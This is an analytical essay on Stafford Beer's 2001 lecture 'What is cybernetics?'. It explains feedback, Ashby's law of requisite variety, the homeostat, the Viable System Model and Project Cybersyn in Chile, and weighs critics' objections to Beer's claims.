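# Stafford Beer's lecture "What is cybernetics?" (Valladolid, 2001)

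## The lecture and the misunderstandings it answers

"What is cybernetics?" is a lecture that the British management theorist Stafford Beer (1926–2002) gave in October 2001 at the University of Valladolid in Spain, on receiving an honorary doctorate. Cybernetics is the study of regulation, including self-regulation, in systems of any kind, whether machines, organisms or organisations. The printed version, Beer's *What is cybernetics?* (2002), is eleven pages long. It covers popular notions of the subject, the real difficulties of defining it, the origin of the word, control that is part of the process it controls, the government of an economy in real time, and the state of the world in autumn 2001.

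Beer came to cybernetics through industry. He left University College London for the army in 1944 and, according to INFORMS's *Brief Biography*, never returned to formal education. From 1949 to 1961 he worked for United Steel, where he built a group for operational research (the use of scientific methods to help managers decide) that grew to more than seventy people. He then ran the consultancy SIGMA until 1966, spent four years as development director of the International Publishing Corporation, and worked as an independent consultant from 1970. His best-known client was Salvador Allende's government in Chile, for which he designed Project Cybersyn, a system for managing nationalised industry, between 1971 and 1973. Writers usually credit him with ten books. Grogan (2022), in *Stafford Beer Bibliography to January 1994*, lists thirteen, of which ten concern management and cybernetics if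 a volume of selected papers is counted. The other three include a book of poems.

José Pérez Ríos, who had applied Beer's ideas in his own research, was Beer's sponsor for the doctorate at Valladolid and gave the laudatio, a formal speech of praise. In *Laudatio*, Pérez Ríos (2001) presented Beer above all as an opponent of reductionism, the practice of explaining a whole by studying its parts separately. He granted that reductionism had produced the technology that transformed the world, but argued that it works badly for social problems, where the trouble lies in how the parts affect one another. He also recalled that Valladolid had taken part in 1995 and 1996 in the first electronic trial of Beer's method for discussion without a hierarchy, in which thirty cyberneticians from sixteen countries prepared a joint publication over the internet in eight months. He closed by hoping that Beer's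 work would stay unfinished for many years, but Beer died ten months later.

Beer began his reply by apologizing for not speaking Spanish. He explained that he had last used the language almost thirty years before, in circumstances so painful that he still found it difficult to speak. He was referring to Chile. He called the attacks on New York, only weeks earlier, a crime that the world would long commemorate. He hoped that Spanish speakers at least would also commemorate 11 September 1973, when Allende died in a military coup that began a long period of repression. The shared date mattered to him personally, and mentioning it also prepared the audience for the political conclusions he drew at the end of the lecture.

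The journal *Kybernetes* published the lecture on 1 March 2002 (volume 31, number 2, pages 209–219). Beer was a founding honorary patron of the journal, according to Rudall's *Editorial* (2004). In 2004 the journal accidentally printed the lecture again, in an issue devoted to Beer's memory (volume 33, numbers 3/4, pages 853–863). The publisher has since withdrawn the reprint, and the *Erratum* (2004) directs readers to cite the 2002 version. The contents list of *Volume 33 Issue 3/4* shows six articles withdrawn for the same reason.

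There is little evidence that this was Beer's last address. The Cybernetics Society calls it that on its memorial page but gives no supporting argument. His partner, the cybernetician Allenna Leonard, writes in *Stafford Beer* (2017) that he went on writing and speaking until his final illness began in 2002, so a later, unpublished talk is quite possible. It would be safer to call this lecture "his last known formal address".

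### System, regulation and feedback

A system here is a set of parts that affect one another, so that the whole behaves in ways that no part does alone. Where it begins and ends depends partly on who is looking and why. Regulation means keeping some condition of a system within limits, or moving it towards a goal, despite disturbances. Feedback is information about a system's results that returns to it and changes what it does next.

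In *Cybernetics* (1948), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who gave the field its name, explained feedback with the example of picking up a pencil. Hardly anyone knows which muscles this requires, and nobody wills them to contract in sequence. In Wiener's account, a person wills only the result, and the nervous system receives a continuous report of how far the hand still is from the pencil. Each stage of the movement reduces that distance. The report comes partly from the eye but mostly from sensation in the muscles and joints. Some diseases destroy this sensation, and a patient who cannot compensate by sight cannot pick up the pencil.

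Too much correction is as bad as too little. Suppose the hand is 10 centimetres from the pencil and at each step moves by k times the remaining distance. Each step then multiplies the remaining distance by (1 − k). If k is 0.5, the distances are 10, 5, 2.5 and keep shrinking smoothly. If k is 1.5, the hand overshoots by 5, comes back too far by 2.5, and eventually settles. If k is 2.5, the errors are 10, −15, 22.5 and grow without limit. In real machines and nerves, information about the error also arrives late, and this delay means the errors start growing at lower values of k.

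Engineers knew this oscillation well and called it hunting. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow encountered it during the Second World War while working on how to aim anti-aircraft guns, and they began to suspect that voluntary movement depends on feedback too. If so, some illness ought to make people overshoot in the same way. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether such an illness existed, and he answered at once that it did. It is called purpose tremor, and it often accompanies injury to the cerebellum.

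Wiener's circle concluded from results like this that engineers and physiologists were working on the same problems under different names. The two groups had no common vocabulary, and every existing term was too biased toward one side. In 1947 the circle settled on "cybernetics", from the Greek for steersman, and Wiener defined the field in his book of the following year as "control and communication theory, whether in the machine or in the animal". This defines the field by its subject matter and leaves open whether it has laws of its own.

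### Freezing people, and better guesses

More than fifty years later, Beer could still assume that most people had only a hazy idea of what "cybernetics" meant. People had often assured him that it was about freezing people, confusing it with cryogenics. The prefix has added to the confusion because it is now used in words far removed from its original meaning. MIT Libraries' *Year 88* (2011) traces "cyborg", "cyberspace" and "cyberpunk" back to Wiener's work.

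Better-informed listeners knew that cybernetics concerned systems and their regulation, and tended to identify it with whichever science of regulation they had met. Some thought it was a branch of engineering, the study of servo-mechanisms, devices that correct their own position by measuring their error. Others had heard of training through behavioural psychology and thought of pigeons, or of rats in mazes. Beer remarked that the most advanced control machinery known is surely the human central nervous system, which would suggest neurophysiology. The last two sciences on his list are econometrics (the statistical study of economies) and ecology.

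Beer thought there was truth in all of these guesses except the one about freezing. A rat that finds food at the end of one passage runs the maze differently next time, so the result of its behaviour changes what it does later. Predators multiply when prey is plentiful, and then reduce the prey that their own numbers depend on. A central bank that raises interest rates because prices have risen is correcting an error after measuring it. Each science studies regulation in one kind of system, and each guess is wrong only because it mistakes part of the subject for the whole.

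The guess that cybernetics is neurophysiology also has a historical basis. Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain*, a history of the field in Britain, identifies an interest in the adaptive brain as common to its first two generations, and places Beer in the second. Beer developed his model of organisations from his study of the nervous system, but he insisted that the model was not an analogy. He thought that the brain and the firm obey the same principles, and that the brain was merely a good place to find them.

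None of this yields a short definition, and Beer had a joke about that. Three men are about to be executed, and the prison governor grants each a last request. The first asks for a priest. The second, a professor of cybernetics, wants to give a final and definitive answer to the question of what cybernetics is. The third, one of the professor's doctoral students, asks to go second.

Beer blamed the universities for the deeper difficulty. A subject that belongs partly to engineering, partly to physiology and partly to economics fits in no single department, and academics defend the boundaries between departments. He called this condition "Hardening of the Faculties", after hardening of the arteries, and asked whether God knows the difference between physics and chemistry. The expected answer is no, because people drew the line between the two sciences for their own convenience.

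This argument is only partly convincing. Chemical bonds do obey the laws of physics, and in that sense chemistry and physics are not separate. But a border that people drew for convenience may still reflect a real difference in what knowledge is useful. A chemist planning the synthesis of a drug works with concepts and rules of thumb that physicists have little use for, and would make very slow progress by calculating the behaviour of every electron.

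### The reading machine

Beer's best evidence that the borders hide something is a story from the early days of the field. A brain expert saw the diagram of a machine to help blind people read and mistook it for a drawing of part of the visual cortex, the region that deals with sight. Later, the same figure of ten cycles per second turned up for both the machine and the cortex.

Wiener told the same story in the introduction to *Cybernetics*, which he finished in November 1947, months after the events. In his account, Warren McCulloch, an American neurophysiologist, had to design an apparatus that would let blind people read a printed page by ear. Turning type into tones with a photoelectric cell was easy, and inventors had already done it. The hard part was making the same letter produce much the same pattern of sound at any size. McCulloch's device read each piece of type at a set of magnifications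 in turn, so that one of them would match a standard of fixed size.

Gerhardt von Bonin, a neuroanatomist, saw a diagram of this arrangement and immediately asked whether it showed the fourth layer of the visual cortex. His question prompted McCulloch to work out a theory with the young logician Walter Pitts, in which the cortex recognises shapes by a similar scan, running through a set of transformed versions of what the eye sees. From the number of nerve junctions that a signal must cross in one complete cycle, they estimated that a scan takes about a tenth of a second. That is about the period of the alpha rhythm, an electrical wave in the brain that other researchers had already tentatively connected with vision on other grounds.

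Beer had a good source for his main points, but Wiener was more guarded than "ten cycles per second" suggests. He wrote of "anatomic clues" and compared a time "of the order of" a tenth of a second with the "approximate" period of the rhythm. Such an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and still look like a match, and many processes in the body take about a tenth of a second.

The similarity of the diagrams shows that an engineer and a brain can face the same problem, here recognising a shape regardless of its size. It also gave McCulloch and Pitts a useful hypothesis about the cortex that they might not have reached by anatomy alone. But it cannot show that the cortex solves the problem as the machine did, because a wiring diagram records only connections, and the same connections can serve quite different operations. Von Bonin had only asked a question. Later research took a different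 direction, with the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recording from single cells in the visual cortex. Jack Cowan, reviewing the outcome, credits them with showing that the cortex and the regions beyond it detect features and recognise patterns in context. That agrees with McCulloch about where recognition happens but does not particularly support the scan.

Wiener's introduction contains a better example, in which the borrowing produced a number that could be checked. In Mexico in 1946, he and Rosenblueth fixed a cat's thigh muscle to a lever under load and tapped it until it fell into clonus, a regular series of contractions. They treated the muscle, its nerves and the spinal cord as a feedback loop that had begun to oscillate. They measured how fast single impulses passed through each part, then calculated the frequency of the contractions by the methods engineers used for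 faulty servo-mechanisms. The calculation gave 13.9 contractions per second. The observed rates ranged from 7 to 30 but mostly lay between about 12 and 17. For this calculation they had to express nerve activity on a logarithmic scale, and Wiener warned that the experiments were being repeated and might refute the result. Still, if the theory was wrong, the calculated rate could have been far from the observed ones, whereas it is hard to say what would have counted against the resemblance of two diagrams.

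### One science or several

Beer concluded from such cases that knowledge is a unity which the universities have cut into pieces. The statistician Cosma Shalizi came to nearly the opposite view in his notebook entry *Cybernetics* (1996), writing that cybernetics "seems to have dissolved into the others". He argues that if cybernetics is the study of abstract machines in general, it is the same thing as dynamics or the theory of computation and needs no other name. If it is instead a science of communication and control, it has to cover animals, machines and societies, which exercise control by very different means. They share only very general requirements, such as feedback and a channel for information, and every field that needs these ideas already has them. Some control in animals uses no feedback at all.

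Shalizi gives the example of *Spikes*, a book on how nerve cells carry information. He says it would once have passed for a masterpiece of biological cybernetics, but is now simply good neuroscience that uses some information theory.

Wiener himself gave a further reason for caution about applying cybernetics to society. He agreed that feedback plays an important part in society, but when the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to give much of his energy to that side of the subject, he declined. He argued that sound statistics need long runs of data under constant conditions, and that societies do not stay constant long enough. For example, he saw no great use in combining the economics of the steel industry before and after the Bessemer process. The success of cybernetics with a cat's muscle therefore does not show that it will succeed with a government. Beer, who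 started out in the steel industry, made his career in the application that Wiener had turned down.

There is still a good reply to Shalizi. Cybernetics can accept that muscles, guns and ministries work by different mechanisms, because the arithmetic of overshooting is the same whatever the parts are made of. A correction that is too strong or too late will cause oscillation in a limb, or in a warehouse whose manager doubles every order after a shortage. As for the charge that cybernetics is only dynamics under another name, Beer once defined it more narrowly. According to the historian Andrew Pickering, in The Santiago Boys' July 2022 interview *Andy Pickering*, Beer defined it as the science of exceedingly complex systems. Nobody can write down the equations that ordinary dynamics would need to start from for these systems, so understanding them may require a different kind of knowledge.

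In August 2021 Shalizi conceded that his entry was a little harsh, and possibly unfair on one point. He had assumed that ideas such as the need for an effective feedback channel were already known wherever they were useful, and he now thought this too optimistic. Managers and ministers, the people Beer worked for, may need a separate science to remind them of feedback, even if physiologists and control engineers do not.

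That makes a fair case for teaching cybernetics across the faculties, but it falls well short of establishing the unity of knowledge. The same rule can hold in physiology and in management, and someone who has mastered one field still has nearly everything to learn about the other.

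## Cybernetics as steering: Beer's definition of control

Beer introduced his own answer by describing a common mistake about control. Most people picture an operator who pulls a lever and gets exactly the result he intended. Beer granted that this works on trivial machines, such as pocket calculators, which always give the same output for the same input. Anyone who knows which input gives which output can fully control such a machine.

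The term "trivial machine" comes from the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster, who considered a machine non-trivial if its response depended on its own past. Beer based the distinction on chance instead. He claimed that lever-pulling never works on a whole system with any probabilistic element, such as the weather, people, markets or the political economy. "Never" is too strong, since a government that cuts off a factory's electricity will almost certainly stop production, however unpredictable the staff. But such levers give only crude results. The same factory may well respond differently to the same instruction on a Monday and a Friday.

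Beer therefore defines a complex system as under control if something can still be done to bring it to a predictable goal, even though its variables are too many to count, too uncertain to express and too difficult even to understand. Certainty then applies to the final result rather than to each single action. The American Society for Cybernetics reprints the passage in *Definitions of Cybernetics*, a collection by Umpleby and Richards (1982) that the society has continued to extend.

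Beer thought that Wiener had found just the right word for this kind of control in the long ships of ancient Greece. Rain, wind and tides struck these ships unpredictably, but the man at the rudder could watch a distant lighthouse and keep adjusting the tiller to head for it. The Greeks had called him *kubernetes*, or steersman, since Homer, and English spelling turns this into "cybernetics". (The lighthouse is an anachronism for Homer, whose Odysseus steers by the stars, but the example works equally well with a star.) The Latin form of the same word gave English "governor". Before Wiener, the physicist André-Marie Ampère had used the Greek word for the art of governing, and the Polish philosopher Bronisław Trentowski had used it, around 1849, for the art of governing a nation.

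The steersman works by feedback, like the hand reaching for Wiener's pencil. He keeps reducing the error between where the bow points and where the light is, and he does not need to know whether a gust or a current caused the error.

In a steady cross-current, though, a steersman who only keeps the bow on the light drifts sideways and arrives by a longer, curved route, while a navigator who had measured the current would have aimed to one side and gone straight. If the current is faster than the ship, the steersman may never arrive. He also can't detect a rock below the surface by watching the light.

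### Who chooses the light

Beer's image leaves open who chooses the light before the steering starts. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, on whose work Beer relied heavily, assigned that choice to a separate role. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) adds a controller, who sets the target and whom the regulator must obey. If the regulator is perfect, the controller gets whatever outcome he names, regardless of the disturbances. Better steering therefore gives more power to whoever picks the target, and the theory of regulation provides no way to judge that choice.

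Another difficulty with the analogy is that Beer's steersman only has to move a tiller, while the head of an organisation works through people, who may have different goals. Plato described this problem in the *Republic*, where the sailors fight over the helm although none of them has studied navigation. He concluded that those with the knowledge should steer. Beer could hardly accept this conclusion, because he had designed Cybersyn for a government that had promised workers a share in planning. Rod Thomas of Newcastle Business School warns that a science of communication and control must be used very sensitively, or it could become a means of denying people their freedom.

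Beer's definition of control does not rule out coercion. A slave-driver who keeps his galley pointed at the light has it under control in Beer's sense just as much as a captain with a willing crew. The best defence of Beer is that unwilling crews make steering worse. If the lookout keeps quiet and the rowers pull at half strength, the steersman loses information as well as power. That gives him a practical reason to consult the crew, but a weak one wherever force is easy to use.

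### Variety and Ashby's law

Ashby's law of requisite variety partly explains how a steersman can know whether he has enough rudder to deal with disturbances when nobody can list them. Beer invokes the law in the lecture when he discusses terrorism. His account of the steersman makes sense without it, but the law turns the image into something one can calculate.

Variety is the number of different states a system can be in. It depends partly on the observer. In Ashby's example, a semaphore has two arms that can each take eight positions, making 64 combinations. From far away, an observer can't tell which arm is which and can distinguish only 36 combinations.

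Suppose that wind and tide push a ship's heading off course by a whole number of degrees, from 4 to port (−4) to 4 to starboard (+4), giving nine possible disturbances. The rudder has only three settings, which turn the ship by −3, 0 or +3 degrees. The steersman sees the push and then chooses a setting. The remaining error is the push plus the turn.

| Push | Rudder −3 | Rudder 0 | Rudder +3 | Smallest error available |
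|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −7 | −4 | −1 | −1 |
| −3 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −5 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −4 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| +1 | −2 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| +2 | −1 | +2 | +5 | −1 |
| +3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | 0 |
| +4 | +1 | +4 | +7 | +1 |

If the steersman never moves the rudder, the nine pushes lead to nine different errors. By choosing the best setting for each push, he can reduce these to three (−1, 0 and +1), but no further. A single setting never turns two different pushes into the same error, so no number occurs twice in a column of the table. With three settings, each error therefore occurs at most three times and can be the outcome for at most three pushes, so nine pushes lead to at least 9 ÷ 3 = 3 different errors. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. To hold the ship exactly on the light against all nine pushes, the steersman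 would need nine settings.

This minimum is not always achievable. Ashby's table also has nine disturbances and three responses, but its outcomes are arranged less conveniently, and even the best choice of responses leaves five outcomes. Having as many responses as disturbances is not always enough either. In sheltered water, where the only pushes are −1, 0 and +1, the rudder has three settings for three disturbances, but turning the ship by 3 degrees would only make the error larger, so the errors stay as they were.

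Ashby usually measured variety in bits, that is, by its logarithm to base 2, which turns the division into a subtraction. With V_D for the variety of the disturbances, V_R for that of the responses and V_O for that of the outcomes:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

In the example, V_D is log₂ 9, about 3.17 bits, and V_R is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. The difference is also about 1.58 bits, which corresponds to three outcomes.

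Having many possible responses helps a regulator only if he knows what he is responding to. Ashby concluded that nobody's capacity as a regulator can exceed his capacity as a channel of communication, and illustrated this with an exercise about a ship. The bridge can signal one of nine speeds to the engine room every five seconds, and the wheel can select one of fifty rudder positions every second. Together these carry about 6.3 bits per second, which in practice is normally enough to keep a ship safe. The gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten the ship therefore cannot normally exceed about 6.3 bits per second.

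The condition about columns matters because the real sea breaks it. Wind, swell and current can combine in hundreds of ways that all push the bow 2 degrees to port, and one rudder setting corrects every one of them. Ashby extended the law to cover this. If each response leads to the same outcome for k different disturbances, the minimum falls by log₂ k:

V_O ≥ V_D − log₂ k − V_R

Suppose there are 900 possible states of the weather, a hundred for each of the nine pushes. The minimum is then 900 ÷ (100 × 3), which is still three. The steersman can regulate without being able to list the weather's states because he only has to match their effects on his heading. This extension makes it easier to reconcile Beer's variables "too many to count" with a law that depends on counting.

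A regulator who has too little variety can reduce the variety that reaches him or increase the variety of his responses. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby’s law of requisite variety*, calls these attenuating and amplifying, and describes them as major themes of Beer's work on management. A captain attenuates by staying in harbour during winter storms, and amplifies by fitting a rudder with finer settings. Ashby found both in nature. A tortoise's shell keeps disturbances out, whereas a fencer without armour must watch his opponent closely and parry each thrust. A shoe shop attenuates by selling only whole sizes, though it loses some customers, and amplifies by letting its assistants settle complaints themselves.

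Writers disagree about what kind of law this is. Ashby insisted that it owes nothing to experiment. It concerns the possible arrangements of a table, and he compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it a limited tautology and warns that people who take it for an empirical truth may overlook other ways of designing a controller. Shalizi, despite his doubts about cybernetics as a separate science, admires it in his notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* as a very simple theorem with profound consequences. Both can be right, because the theorem is always true but applies only to situations that meet its conditions, and only observation can show whether a particular situation does. Beer was less careful. In a passage from his *Management Science* (1968), quoted by Berrisford (2017) in *Beer's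 ideas*, he presented the law as a natural law and required a control to generate as much variety as the situation it controls, leaving out the condition about columns.

### Ashby's terms in organisations

Graham Berrisford, who writes on the design of business systems, has objected at length to this use of Ashby. The post *Graham Berrisford on Beer and Ashby* (2019) reproduces his view that Beer stretched cybernetics beyond what Ashby would have considered science.

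Part of Berrisford's case is that the measure of variety depends on which variables somebody has chosen to watch. For a thermostat, only two states of a room matter, too cold and warm enough. A large business has thousands of variables and many people watching different ones, so Berrisford considers its variety incalculable. He asks what the variety of a nation of a million citizens would be if each were rich or poor and communist or capitalist, and he thinks Ashby's measure cannot take account of such a population.

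A nation's variety can in fact be measured once someone decides which differences matter. If a government must know which of four groups each of a million citizens belongs to, there are 4^1,000,000 possibilities, or two million bits. If it only needs to know how many people belong to each group, about 57 bits are enough. But Berrisford is right that a nation or a firm has no variety of its own until someone has made that choice, and managers who speak of "the variety of the business" usually haven't made it.

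Berrisford's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that having enough variety is necessary for control but not sufficient. The regulator must also be tightly coupled to the system and must not share control of the system's critical variables with anyone else. An engineer can arrange this inside a machine, but in an organisation people make up their own minds, and several regulators may act on the same person, as parents and teachers do on a child.

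Beer could reply that a steersman never has sole control of the ship, because wind and tide turn it too, and that he can treat other people's levers as further disturbances. Beer could also say that a minimum is useful even without exact figures. Nobody has to calculate in bits to see that a head office with five kinds of instruction will fail if its branches have fifty kinds of trouble, each needing a different remedy.

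But employees, unlike the wind a steersman faces, can anticipate an order and act before it arrives. Ashby's table assumes that the disturbance comes first and the regulator responds with full knowledge of it. When that assumption fails, outcomes vary more than the law's minimum. The law still holds, but it is much more useful for showing that a controller must fail than that he will succeed.

Berrisford is less convincing about what Ashby would have regarded as science. Ashby applied the law to a dictatorship and concluded that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was only that of one man. He conceded that only the future could test this claim and that its main virtue for the moment was its exactness. Berrisford even quotes Ashby's hope that a regulatory organisation might bring harmony into society. Beer went further than Ashby in applying cybernetics to society, but Ashby had already suggested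 doing so.

### Other definitions

On other occasions, Beer had defined cybernetics by its purpose, as "the science of effective organization", and by what it studies, exceedingly complex systems, which Pickering told The Santiago Boys may be changing all the time. The lecture's account of control connects these definitions by describing how an organisation can be effective although nobody fully understands it. The definitions still differ slightly in scope, since one of Ashby's first illustrations of regulation is a water bath with a thermostat, which is not exceedingly complex.

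Ashby also spoke of steersmanship, but his conception was more abstract. He compared cybernetics to geometry, which studies all possible shapes, whether or not they exist on earth. Cybernetics likewise studies all possible machines, including those that neither people nor nature have yet made. Louis Couffignal, a French pioneer of computing, defined it more practically as the art of securing efficient operation. His definition doesn't mention information or feedback, so it would also cover the work of a well-drilled ambulance crew.

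In 1961 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask arranged these views on a line from Wiener's science of control and communication to Couffignal's art. He placed Ashby and Beer in between and found their views compatible. Pask also described cybernetics as "the art and science of manipulating defensible metaphors". Beer might not have welcomed this description, because he always denied that his comparison of the firm with the brain was a metaphor.

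Larry Richards began collecting such definitions in 1987, when he was president of the American Society for Cybernetics. Umpleby and Richards record that he wanted to show that cybernetics might be unusual in having many legitimate definitions without contradicting itself, and to get people talking about why each author had chosen theirs. Von Foerster similarly thought that you learn little about cybernetics from a definition of it, but a lot about the person who supplied it. This fits Beer, a manager who put organisation at the centre.

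Richards's view works well where the definitions describe different sides of one activity, as "steering" and "effective organization" do, but less well where they differ on what belongs to the subject. Anyone planning a course in cybernetics still has to decide whether to include the thermostat, which Ashby's definition covers and Beer's "exceedingly complex systems" excludes.

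## Self-regulation: the weather vane, the computer and the Chilean economy

Beer thought the best regulation is built into the process that goes out of control, so that correction is immediate. He called this intrinsic control. His example is a weather vane, which the wind itself turns, so nobody has to measure the wind and adjust the vane. A steersman, by contrast, has to notice an error before he can move the tiller.

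A weather vane has more surface behind its pivot than in front. When the wind shifts, it strikes the tail from one side and pushes it round, and the sideways push disappears once the tail lies directly downwind. The wind therefore both causes the error and corrects it. The correction starts immediately, but a real vane has weight, so it swings past the right heading and back before it settles.

A weather vane keeps itself aligned with the wind, but people use it only as a measuring instrument, so it is questionable whether it controls anything. The fantail of a windmill would have been a better example. This is a small wheel set at right angles to the sails. When the wind shifts, it spins the fantail, which turns the cap of the mill through a train of gears until the sails face the wind again. James Watt's governor regulated the speed of steam engines in a similar way. The engine spun a pair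 of heavy balls, and if it ran too fast, they swung outward and partly closed the steam valve. Control is as intrinsic to these devices as it is to the vane, and they regulate something people care about. In all three, the maker also built in the goal, which matters for the later dispute about Chile.

### Nine months late

Beer contrasted the vane with governments, which he said manage their economies with statistics that are nine months out of date. In *Brain of the Firm*, whose second edition (1981) contains his account of Chile, he had already given roughly the same delay for the most advanced countries in 1971.

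By 2001, nine months was too long an estimate of the delay for the headline figures. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis published its first estimate of gross domestic product for July to September 2001 on 31 October, the same month as Beer's lecture. Britain took about as long, and the euro area took a little over two months. Eurostat has since cut its delay to about 30 days, and Britain now also publishes a monthly estimate about six weeks after the month ends. Even just before a new American figure comes out, the latest one available describes a quarter that began only about seven months earlier.

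Beer could reply that he meant the complete picture. First estimates rest partly on guesses about missing data that can be wrong. American statisticians first reported that output in the last quarter of 2008 had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent, and later revisions more than doubled that figure. Detailed tables of what each industry buys from the others still take years. Beer also complained that governments paid econometricians to project old data "only into the present", and forecasters still do this.

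Late corrections can make an economy swing more widely, just as they do with a limb. Suppose demand rises and falls in a regular three-year cycle, and a government takes eighteen months to measure a slump, decide what to do and spend the money. The money then arrives at the peak of the boom. If slow statistics account for nine of those months, instant data would still leave a nine-month delay, and the money would arrive when demand was back to normal and rising. Real-time information would help, but unlike a weather vane, the government would still have to wait for cabinet meetings and building contracts.

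### The computer and the homeostat

Intrinsic control deals with a known kind of error. For unforeseen disturbances, Beer used the idea of ultrastability, the capacity to stay within safe limits by changing behaviour when a critical measure fails.

Beer's example in the lecture was the protection of a computer. Its owners know that the room may overheat and that someone may try to break in, so they install a thermostat and hire guards. For dangers that nobody has thought of, Beer proposed testing a few critical factors and, if any of them fails, removing the computer from the building without first diagnosing the cause. He had earlier described fail-safe devices in much the same way, as shutting down a whole plant when some critical variable passes its limit, before anyone knows why.

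The idea of ultrastability came from Ashby, who in 1948 built a machine he called the homeostat to demonstrate it. In *The Cybernetic Brain*, Pickering identifies the homeostat as Beer's key model for thinking about adaptive systems. It had four identical units, each with a magnet that moved a needle, and each unit sent the others a current that depended on its needle's position. If the settings were stable, pushing one needle made all four swing and return to the centre. If they were unstable, a needle moved towards the end of its range until it passed a safe limit, when a switch changed that unit's settings to the next of 25 sets of values, which Ashby had chosen at random. If the new settings did not help, the switch moved to the next set a few seconds later.

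The four switches allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, and the machine stopped changing when it reached one that kept every needle within limits. When Ashby reversed a connection or tied two needles together, the homeostat usually settled into a new stable arrangement, although he had not prepared it for that damage.

Beer's computer and Ashby's homeostat both respond to a failing measure without identifying the cause. But the homeostat searches for a response, whereas the computer's owners have only one, prepared in advance. If one combination in twenty is stable, a random search needs about twenty trials on average. The homeostat can fail nineteen times because a bad setting does it no harm, but a computer in a burning building gets only one attempt. Beer's example is therefore simpler than Ashby's ultrastability and closer to an ordinary evacuation plan. The single response works because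 leaving the building is right for almost any danger confined to it, just as one rudder setting corrects for many kinds of weather.

The plan still requires a good deal of foresight. The owners have to choose the right critical factors. If they monitor only temperature, smoke and electrical supply, they won't detect an intruder who copies the files. Moving the computer also won't fix a fault inside it. The owners need a safe place with power to take it, and a way to get there in time, which they won't have if a flood closes the roads. But they have much less to think about, because they monitor a few vital measures instead of trying to anticipate an endless list of possible causes.

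Unlike a computer, an economy cannot move elsewhere, so if its vital measures fail, it has to rearrange itself in place, as the homeostat does.

### Viable systems inside viable systems

Beer called a system viable if it can sustain itself and survive, with limited autonomy. Thomas (2006) explains in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?* that Beer took the word from embryology, where it means capable of independent existence. Viable systems still depend on others, as a baby does for food and a firm does for customers.

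Recursion is the repetition of the same structure at every level. A firm contains departments and belongs to an industry, and if all of these are viable, Beer expected to find the same five functions in each. They make up his Viable System Model:

- System One consists of the operations that do the organisation's actual work, each of which is itself a viable system.
- System Two stops those operations from disrupting one another, as a school timetable keeps two classes from turning up in the same room.
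- System Three runs the operations as a whole in the present, sharing out resources and holding managers to account.
- System Four looks outward and ahead, and plans how the organisation should adapt.
- System Five sets policy and settles conflicts between present business and future plans.

The higher functions limit autonomy, but Beer's rule was that they should intervene only as far as needed to hold the whole together. The judgement of how much intervention that requires is therefore very important, and in a government System Five would normally make it. Beer had put the president in System Five in his first paper for the Chileans. But when he sketched the model for Allende in November 1971 and drew the last box, Allende leaned back and said, "at last, el pueblo" (the people).

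### How Cybersyn was meant to work

Project Cybersyn applied the model to Chile's nationalised industry. Engineers were to visit each factory, chart its production and agree with the workers' committee on ten or a dozen key measures, such as stocks of raw material, output at a bottleneck, and absenteeism, which Beer took as a rough sign of morale. The factory would send the figures to Santiago every day by telex, a network of teleprinters.

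A computer in Santiago turned the figures into ratios. Suppose a mill weaves 600 metres of cloth a day, could weave 800 with its present machines and staff, and could weave 1,000 if investment removed its bottlenecks. Its "productivity" is 600/800 = 0.75 and its "latency" is 800/1,000 = 0.8. Multiplying them gives its overall performance, 0.6. Because ratios have no units, one program could handle cloth, cement and fish.

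The program, Cyberstride, tested whether a new ratio reflected chance, a passing error or the start of a lasting change. If the change looked real, the computer sent the factory a warning. If the factory didn't fix the problem within an agreed recovery time, a second warning went to the next level up, and in principle an unsolved problem could reach the minister. Beer called this second warning "algedonic", from the Greek for pain and pleasure.

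This is much quicker than national accounts, but the control is not intrinsic, as it is in the weather vane. Somebody had to write down the figures, a typist had to send them, and a distant computer had to process them before the factory received any feedback. Beer would have preferred a small computer in every factory, but Chile could not afford them, so he made do with two large machines in the capital.

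### What Cybersyn achieved

In the lecture, Beer claimed that the project had eleven levels of recursion, that it covered two-thirds of the "social economy" (the nationalised sector) within two years, and that none of its information was more than 24 hours old. Pérez Ríos repeated the last two claims in his speech at the same ceremony, but he was summarising Beer's book, so his speech is not independent support.

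The eleven levels probably describe the model, not the working system. Beer's first Chilean paper has ten nested levels: worker, working group, department, plant, firm, sector, industry as a whole, government, nation and the world of nations. The government soon added an eleventh by inserting four branches between the sectors and industry as a whole. Cybersyn dealt only with the industrial levels in the middle.

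The claim of two-thirds depends on what counts as covered. Beer's book reports about 60 per cent of enterprises in October 1972 and, elsewhere in it, about 70 per cent of the sector at around the same time. It adds that many of the measures had not yet been calibrated. The historian Eden Medina reports that 26.7 per cent of nationalised companies, accounting for half of the sector's revenue, had joined to some degree by May 1973. One later estimate is that engineers fully modelled and connected only about twenty factories. These figures can all be roughly right, since a company may join a network long before a computer checks its production every day. But "two-thirds" is misleading about how much of the economy the system was regulating.

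The 24-hour claim is plausible for messages on the telex network, but much less so for the rest of the system. Beer had wanted a program that could examine tens of thousands of measures a day. In May 1972, adjusting the software to eight series of figures took a week, and by July the software was routinely processing thirty. The final version produced its first printout that November. A separate program, Checo, simulated the economy as a whole, but it ran on ordinary national statistics, which had the delays Beer complained about. He called his plan to feed it fresh figures from the factories every day "a dream unfulfilled".

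The operations room is the best-known part of Cybersyn, thanks to photographs of its futuristic chairs and wall screens. It was in experimental working order by 10 January 1973. People in a meeting could call up charts by thumping large buttons in the arms of their chairs, but the charts were slides prepared beforehand, and staff operated some of the other displays by hand. Beer wrote that the room was of course not "running the Chilean economy". In September 1973 Allende ordered the team to move it into the presidential palace, and they had finished the drawings when the coup came.

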